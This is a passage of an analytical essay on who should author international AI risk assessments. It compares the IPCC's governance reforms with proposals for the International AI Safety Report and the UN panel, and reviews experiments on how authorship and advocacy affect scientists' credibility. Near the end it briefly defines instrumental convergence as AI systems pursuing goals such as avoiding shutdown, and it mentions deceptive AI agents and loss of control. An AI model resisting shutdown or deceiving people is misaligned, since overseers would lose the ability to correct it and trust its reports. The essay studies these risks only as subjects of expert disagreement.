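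The council called for guidelines on who could speak publicly for the IPCC and how to do so without going beyond its reports and mandate. It proposed a full-time executive director to run the office and speak for the organisation. It also wanted authors to document that they had considered the full range of thoughtful scientific views, as Environmental Protection's *IAC Recommends Basic Reform of IPCC Management Structure* (2010) reported.

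The IPCC adopted most of this within two years.

| Recommendation | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|
| Limit the chair to one assessment | Set the limit for later elections, with exceptions if governments agree |
| Write a conflict-of-interest policy | Adopted one in 2011 |
| Set formal qualifications for leaders | Agreed on them in 2011 |
| Give guidance on public statements | Adopted a communications strategy in 2012 |
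| Appoint an executive director | Kept the existing secretary's job largely unchanged |
| Document the full range of views | Told authors to identify competing views that have significant support |

Pachauri welcomed the recommendations but declined to resign, and the term limit did not apply to him.

Some of these rules would have helped with AI. A guideline on public statements could have required Bengio to tell the Security Council that he was speaking for himself when he called for licensing. The term limit is harder to apply. Bengio has led three editions of the International AI Safety Report, which puts him over the limit if each edition counts as an assessment, but he has served for less time than a single IPCC term. Since the limit was meant to bring a fresh approach to each assessment, counting editions seems better than counting years.

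The UK government (2010) expressed full confidence in Pachauri but wanted government representatives to lead the discussion of the review, to avoid an apparent conflict of interest. It was less careful in 2024, when its rules for the AI report let the Chair settle objections to a draft he was responsible for.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The IPCC's process is too slow for AI assessments to copy directly. Its current cycle began in July 2023 and should end in late 2029. An AI assessment on that timetable would have started a few months after GPT-4 came out and would still be about three years from completion.

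AI companies also hold much of the best evidence about their systems. The IPCC relies mainly on peer-reviewed research, but Pouget and colleagues point out that the same approach would exclude the most current information about advanced AI. They suggest trusted intermediaries that could collect companies' data, remove sensitive details and pass on the rest.

The most important difference from climate science is that AI researchers disagree about more and have fewer ways to settle their disagreements, because forecasts of catastrophe have no track record. Watson's supporters could dismiss his best-known opponents, an oil company and a government, as self-interested. That is harder to do with Bengio's opponents, because they include a scientist who shared the Turing Award with him.

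Requiring consensus on such a question could favour the milder view. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 experts at a workshop saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI that would combine independently built models of risk. But the experts thought the IPCC's need for consensus had made it vulnerable to governments that wanted low estimates, and that its reports had understated the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of projections. They expected similar pressure from AI developers and their governments.

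Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who has written for every edition of the International AI Safety Report, is more hopeful. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first and reached consensus only through sustained effort. AI experts disagree most about extreme possibilities, and he concedes that consensus can play these down because people agree more easily on expected outcomes.

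### Three proposals for AI

Proposals for choosing authors differently mostly change who appoints them and who can edit their work. The 2024 plan by Pouget and colleagues, which calls for two separate reports, came from experts brought together by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The Oxford initiative later published *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to organise a search for consensus.

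| Proposal | Who writes | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pouget and colleagues, UN report | Scientists working with governments | Governments, much as at the IPCC |
| Pouget and colleagues, independent report | An international group of independent academics | The academics |
| Morse and colleagues | 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government | Two-thirds of a council of 40 countries |
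| Bommasani | Researchers at NeurIPS | Not specified |

Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports, one of them independent. Governments could endorse the independent report's questions but not edit its answers, and a permanent host would replace Britain. They considered the OECD the most competent candidate and the International Science Council, a network of scientific bodies, the most independent. They rated the network of national AI safety institutes as weak on global inclusion.

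Fairness-focused scholars would probably gain most from the UN report, because its broad scope would leave room for subjects such as discrimination and privacy. People worried about catastrophe would gain from the independent report, which would be fast and technical and which governments couldn't dilute. Risk sceptics would gain little, because the independent report would still cover only the dangers of advanced AI, and the plan does not require that report's authors to hold a range of opinions about them. The UN report would take years, and policymakers would have to work out what to do when the two reports' findings conflicted.

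Pouget and colleagues wanted some links between the reports, such as shared advisers or staff, but warned that overly close ties could compromise the independent report. Bengio now leads both, an arrangement they did not propose.

Morse and colleagues propose that the UN Secretary-General nominate the experts and a council of 40 countries approve them. The experts' draft would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to amend it. If all 40 countries voted, changing a sentence would take 27 votes, whereas at the IPCC a single determined government can hold up a sentence. The final report would also need a two-thirds vote, so any 14 countries could protect a sentence from amendment or block the whole report.

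Any country could add a dissenting footnote. Two advisory groups, one for industry and one for civil society, could also add one if their members were unanimous. The experts would be expected to include every credible position, though they would decide which positions were credible.

This plan would probably appeal most to fairness-focused scholars, because it gives civil society a formal role and keeps current company employees off the main committee. The seven members of the UN Scientific Panel who work mainly for companies would be ineligible. A government that disagreed with a finding could publish its objections, which might reassure some sceptics. People worried about catastrophe would have the most to lose, because 27 governments could soften a warning that the scientists wanted to keep. The plan allows for a yearly report, so it would slow publication less than the IPCC's method does,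 but ministers would find it harder to use a finding with several footnotes.

The General Assembly did not create such a council.

**Consensus at NeurIPS.** Bommasani proposes using the NeurIPS conference to help scientists agree on what the evidence means, a separate task from summarising it, which the International AI Safety Report already does. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, far more than any author team. Bommasani suggests three trials that would need few resources: a permanent working group, a special track for papers that try to resolve disagreements, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

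This process would probably increase trust most among risk sceptics. A survey of the whole conference would include thousands of researchers who did not choose careers in AI safety, so it would be less open to the charge that people worried about AI select themselves to take part. Fairness-focused scholars have less reason to welcome it. Many of them are not machine-learning researchers, and Bommasani acknowledges that the AI industry provides many of the conference's attendees, much of its funding and some of its leaders. Bommasani expects conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers to deal with this. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer can step aside from one paper, but a statement about which safety tests regulators should require would affect nearly every company that funds the conference. Anyone who wants a process without Bengio would also be disappointed, since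 he is on the NeurIPS advisory board.

The topics Bommasani suggests are narrow, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy and how laws should define the most dangerous models. Agreement on these would be useful, but a government could not learn from it how likely a catastrophe is. The trials also have no deadline for producing an assessment.

None of these proposals pairs chairs from opposed camps, although that would be the most direct answer to complaints about Bengio. Britain's plan for Watson and Pachauri is only a loose precedent, because both men thought climate change was a serious threat. If Bengio and Narayanan co-chaired the International AI Safety Report and each had a veto, the passage on loss of control might shrink to the few claims they both accept. If each could instead publish his own conclusions on disputed points, ministers would lose a single clear answer but could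 see exactly where the two scientists disagreed.

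## How the mix of authors affects trust in each camp

If Bengio and Narayanan signed the same statement about loss of control, they might persuade readers whom neither could persuade alone. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, mostly with scientists who study climate change or chemicals, but nobody appears to have tested it with people who write AI assessments.

### How a name can change a belief

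Most readers cannot check a claim about biological weapons or deceptive AI agents, so they partly judge the people who make it, and may look for shared values. Someone who has spent a career studying discrimination has reason to trust authors who also care about it, because they are more likely to have looked for the harms that matter to her. Shared values are a better reason to trust a report's choice of topics than its factual claims, because whether a model can help someone make a virus does not depend on anyone's values.

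Readers also compare a statement with what they expected its author to say. They expect Bengio to warn about AI, so they would learn more from the same warning by LeCun, who would presumably need strong evidence to change his mind.

A camp with no authors on a report may reject it without reading it. This can be a sensible use of time if a reader believes the organisers picked only people who would reach a certain conclusion, because she then can't learn about the risk from that conclusion, only about the organisers. Better evidence in the report can't regain her trust because she never sees it.

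### The same finding under different signatures

Readers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a signature should matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that a certain AI risk is serious, which is odds of 1 to 3, and then reads a signed statement calling it serious. She should multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the signers would say this if the risk were serious, divided by the chance that they would say it if the risk were not.

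| Who signs | Chance of signing if the risk is serious | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known worrier | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| A known sceptic | 40% | 5% | 8 | 73% |
| Both, judging independently | 36% | 3% | 12 | 80% |

The sceptic's signature on a warning changes the reader's view much more than the worrier's does, because the sceptic rarely gives warnings. He is not a much better judge, though. If half of all risks were serious, he would be right 67.5% of the time and the worrier 65%.

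Reassurance should be more convincing from the worrier than from the sceptic. If the worrier says the risk is not serious, the reader's belief that it is should fall from 25% to about 8%, but only to 17% if the sceptic says so. A sceptical reader should therefore find the January 2025 edition's reassurance about the AI of its time more convincing because Bengio chaired the report.

If the worrier would sign any warning the sceptic accepted, the two signatures together should raise the reader's belief only to 73%. A name on a contributor list is much weaker evidence than a signature. Advisers don't have to endorse the report, so suppose there is an even chance that the sceptic's name would appear whatever it concluded. The likelihood ratio then falls to 1.33 and the reader's belief rises only to 31%, less than the worrier's signature alone would justify. Narayanan, as a senior adviser, is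 in roughly this position.

The results also depend on what the reader thinks of the signers. A reader should ignore Bengio's warnings if they believe he would give them regardless of the evidence, and LeCun's reassurance if they believe he dismisses AI risks without examining them. Two people can therefore respond differently to the same list of authors without either reasoning badly.

### Experiments on values and expertise

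In 2011 Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, and two colleagues published an experiment on whom people count as an expert. They showed about 1,500 American adults the credentials of fictional scientists with elite degrees and positions, along with an excerpt from each scientist's book. The books covered climate change, nuclear waste and laws on carrying concealed guns. The researchers randomly varied whether the excerpt described the risk as high or low.

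When the climate scientist described the risk as established, participants with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than those with egalitarian values to consider him an expert. When he had the same credentials but described the evidence as unsettled, the egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than the individualists to consider him one.

This suggests that recruiting a sceptic may not win over other sceptics. The reader in the Bayesian example keeps trusting the sceptic after he signs a warning, but Kahan's participants might have decided that he was not an expert. Kahan's fictional scientists had no public record, so the experiment did not test what happens when a well-known sceptic changes position. Critics also dispute Kahan's wider theory, which implies that telling people about a scientific consensus should polarise them further. They argue that most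 studies of such messages have not found this.

Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, came closer to testing the effect of a surprising conclusion. They showed 494 Americans a slide from a talk by a fictional Dr Spence about bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Spence concluded either that the chemical harmed people or that it did not. In some versions, he also stated on the slide that either economic growth or public health should be a top national priority.

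On a seven-point scale, participants trusted Spence 0.89 points less when he said he favoured growth, and 0.46 points less when he said he favoured health, than when he mentioned no values. No group trusted him more for stating his values, not even people who shared them. When Spence favoured health, participants who also put health first trusted him 0.92 points less if he found the chemical harmful. If he found it harmless, they trusted him only 0.19 points less, which was not statistically significant. People were apparently suspicious of a conclusion that fitted the scientist's values, even when they shared those values.

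That result comes from groups of 143 and 165 people. A second experiment by Elliott and colleagues, in which Spence recommended a policy to 482 other participants, only weakly supported it.

Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the first experiment with 988 people and did not find a clear penalty for disclosing values. The estimated loss was 0.12 points (95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.28 to a gain of 0.04). Sharing the scientist's values also made no clear difference after they accounted for which values the scientist held. They did not separately test conclusions that went against a scientist's values, so that finding still needs replication.

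Spence's conclusion mattered far more. Participants rated him about one point more trustworthy if he found harm, and even those who put economic growth first favoured the finding of harm by about three quarters of a point. If the same is true of AI, the public may trust a warning more readily than reassurance, whoever writes it. But Hicks and Lobato's sample had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, and few people have a political identity tied to bisphenol A.

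### Does advocacy cost a scientist credibility?

A chair who campaigns poses a different problem from one who merely has values. The most cited experiment on advocacy by scientists, by John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University, found that it did little harm to their credibility. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, they recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans. Each participant read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview. ScienceBlog lists the six versions of the post, which ranged from describing a recent finding to endorsing limits on coal plant emissions or building more nuclear plants.

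Only the nuclear post damaged Wilson's credibility. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation (*Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*) that conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. Similarly, some readers who object to Bengio's campaigning might distrust him just as much if he stopped.

But a Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy, and later experiments have been less reassuring. *Controversy matters* describes a study of 2,453 Americans that covered flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather. Advocating a solution raised a scientist's credibility in some conditions and lowered it in one. The effect depended largely on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

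*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison that some earlier studies lacked, a scientist who was not an activist. It reports effects as *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

In the first study, 491 Americans each read about two scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other explained research to the public as a "neutral expert". Participants saw the activist as slightly less competent (*d* = 0.15) but agreed with both scientists' messages about equally. The second study, with 636 people, described a scientist arrested at a railway blockade. Participants rated the credibility of that scientist's research at 6.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.2 for a scientist who only taught and did research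 (*d* = 0.54). They also had less trust in the arrested scientist's whole field (*d* = 0.25).

Credibility fell less among people already sympathetic to activism. It dropped from 8.9 to 8.1 among participants who called themselves activists, and from 7.8 to 6.0 among the others. If the same pattern holds for AI, Bengio's advocacy would reduce his credibility most among the people he most needs to convince, and only slightly among his supporters.

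Bengio's speeches and open letters are much closer to what the first study tested than to a railway blockade, so the smaller effect is the better guide. But his calls for regulation may also matter. Thürmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which climate scientists gained credibility by writing articles that suggested education campaigns, but gained none when the articles recommended regulation. Thürmer and colleagues also suggest that scientists who campaign should stress that they are acting as private citizens, though their experiments did not test whether this works. Bengio did not do this at the Security Council.

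The loss of trust can also spread to other people. In October 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports an experiment on how learning about the endorsement affected trust. Among Donald Trump's supporters, learning about it reduced trust in the impartiality of American scientists generally, with a regression coefficient of −0.16. The change among Biden's supporters was close to zero. The endorsement harmed scientists considerably less than it harmed Nature itself, which suggests that an outspoken chair would harm his own reputation more than his colleagues'.

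### What researchers know about trust in AI experts

Climate change may be a poor guide to AI. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, based on a national panel surveyed from 2023 to 2025, found that Americans' opinions of AI scientists depended less on their politics than their opinions of climate scientists did. Americans also thought less of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI research was causing unintended consequences. A scientist who warns about AI might therefore gain trust by sharing the public's unease, whereas a climate scientist would divide the public.

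In *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors*, American adults read a first-person account by a medical scientist who was developing AI for diagnosis. Readers who saw the scientist as benevolent were more absorbed in the story and identified more with the scientist. Seeing the scientist as competent was not associated with either response. But this scientist was building a useful tool and did not have to persuade anyone who thought the work pointless or exaggerated.

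Warnings from famous people may also have less effect than their publicity would lead readers to expect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes the one-sentence statement on extinction that Bengio signed in 2023 as the most successful attempt to get public and media attention, but finds little strong evidence that such warnings have mobilised the public.

Experts are a more relevant audience for a technical report. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of those surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. Some sceptics might change their minds if they read a good assessment. Others may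 never have learned the vocabulary because they had already decided that the subject wasn't worth their time, and they are unlikely to open a report chaired by Bengio.

At least one survey experiment has varied the source of a message about AI, but its subject was the environment. To learn whether authorship matters for these assessments, researchers could take a real finding about loss of control and randomly attribute it to worried scientists, to sceptics or to both. They would first ask participants for their own views, to allow comparison between the camps. After showing the finding, they would ask separately whether it was sound, whether the process seemed fair and how likely the participant now thought the risk was. They could also offer a link to the full report and count who opened it, which would show whether people refuse to read a report when their camp had no part in writing it.

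Finding enough people would be the hard part. Researchers need about 250 people in each group they compare to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. Three camps and three author lists make nine groups, or about 2,250 people. The conference authors whom Roytburg and Miller sorted into safety and ethics would be a good pool to recruit from. Repeating the test with a reassuring finding would double the number of people needed, but it would be worth doing, because people should trust a reassuring finding more when one of its authors is known to worry about AI risk.

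### How the camps received the reports

People worried about catastrophe have mostly welcomed the International AI Safety Report. They have little reason to question the choice of authors, since their camp's best-known scientist chairs the report. After the interim edition, a member of an online forum popular with this camp called the report about as close to a statement of expert consensus as anyone was likely to get. Transformer, which often covers deception by AI models, focused its article about the 2026 edition on the evidence and on what policymakers should do next, and did not question who wrote it.

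Among the risk sceptics who worked on the report, Kapoor has praised it and Varoquaux has presented its findings. This suggests that including sceptics creates trust, but the evidence is weak because those who disliked the project most would probably have refused to join. LeCun's remark that many people in AI safety have an agenda comes closest to a sceptic's complaint about authorship, but he was talking about the field, not either report.

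Ethics scholars have more directly criticised who writes the assessments, though they have focused mainly on the UN report. Salvaggio linked its definition of AI to Bengio's fears, and Tucker and colleagues thought its priorities resembled the research agendas of prominent members. Neither article contains a call for Bengio's removal.

The AI companies have said little in public about who writes the assessments, and none of those that reviewed drafts appears to have objected to the authors. They may be satisfied, or they may just prefer to complain in private. They also have little to gain from arguing publicly with a Turing Award winner about whether their products are safe.

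### The US administration's objections

The United States did not back the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Bengio confirmed this when the report came out, saying that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. They don't appear to have given a reason. The administration had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before, so it may have been avoiding international commitments in general. It may also have disliked the report's content.

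The United States' reasons for opposing the UN Scientific Panel are clearer. In *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, Desmarais quotes the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, who called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said AI governance was "not a matter for the UN to dictate", and wanted the UN to focus on work such as peace and security instead of trying to regulate or stifle strategically important technologies.

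The panel can't regulate or recommend regulation, so Lovelace's description fits it badly. She may have expected other governments to use its findings to justify rules. The administration's other complaint, that the selection was "nontransparent," does concern authorship, but it is about how the UN chose the authors, not their opinions. Desmarais notes that two of the 40 members, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado, represent the United States by nationality, but their presence did not change the vote.

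Tony Oweke argues in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments consider a scientific body legitimate if it responds to their priorities and political circumstances, and that better scientists would not change that.

### Would other authors have changed the response?

Most of the public objections were to something other than the authors.

| Critic | Main objection | Would other authors have helped? |
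|---|---|---|
| Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee | Negative tone and missing human rights | Yes, on human rights |
| Tucker and colleagues | Unexplained priorities, undisclosed interests and reliance on developers' evidence | Partly |
| Salvaggio | A definition of AI that hides human responsibility | Possibly, with fewer computer scientists |
| McNeil | Too much enthusiasm for spreading AI | Possibly |
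| Byline Times | Members' ties to donors | Yes, if the new members had no such ties |
| US administration | The UN's role in AI, and how it chose the members | No, unless the selection process also changed |

Seoighe's case is the best evidence that authors can matter, because Leavy joined after Ireland's objection. But he wanted the content changed, and a willing writer with different expertise could have done that too. Tucker and colleagues would probably still object to a panel of ethics scholars that hid its methods and funding. They might object less strongly, since such a panel would probably write more about discrimination.

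Replacing Bengio as chair would probably have changed the American position little. A sceptical chair might have made the 2026 edition easier for the administration to sign, but only if the administration had objected to its content. Lovelace's main objection would have remained, because it applies to any UN panel on AI.

A new chair could have more effect on sceptical researchers, who do not object in principle to an international report. Some of them might read a report chaired by Narayanan but ignore the same text under Bengio's name. The people who now welcome the report might then trust it less, particularly if its section on loss of control became milder. If the two men chaired it together, each camp would have someone it trusted to object to a bad sentence. The experiments suggest that this would increase trust modestly at best, and Kahan's results suggest a risk that some sceptics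 would stop trusting Narayanan.

The team could keep the same authors and publish a short statement in which Bengio, Narayanan and an ethics scholar such as Alondra Nelson each say which main findings they accept. This would be more informative than adding sceptics to the list of advisers, because readers can't tell from the list what an adviser accepted.
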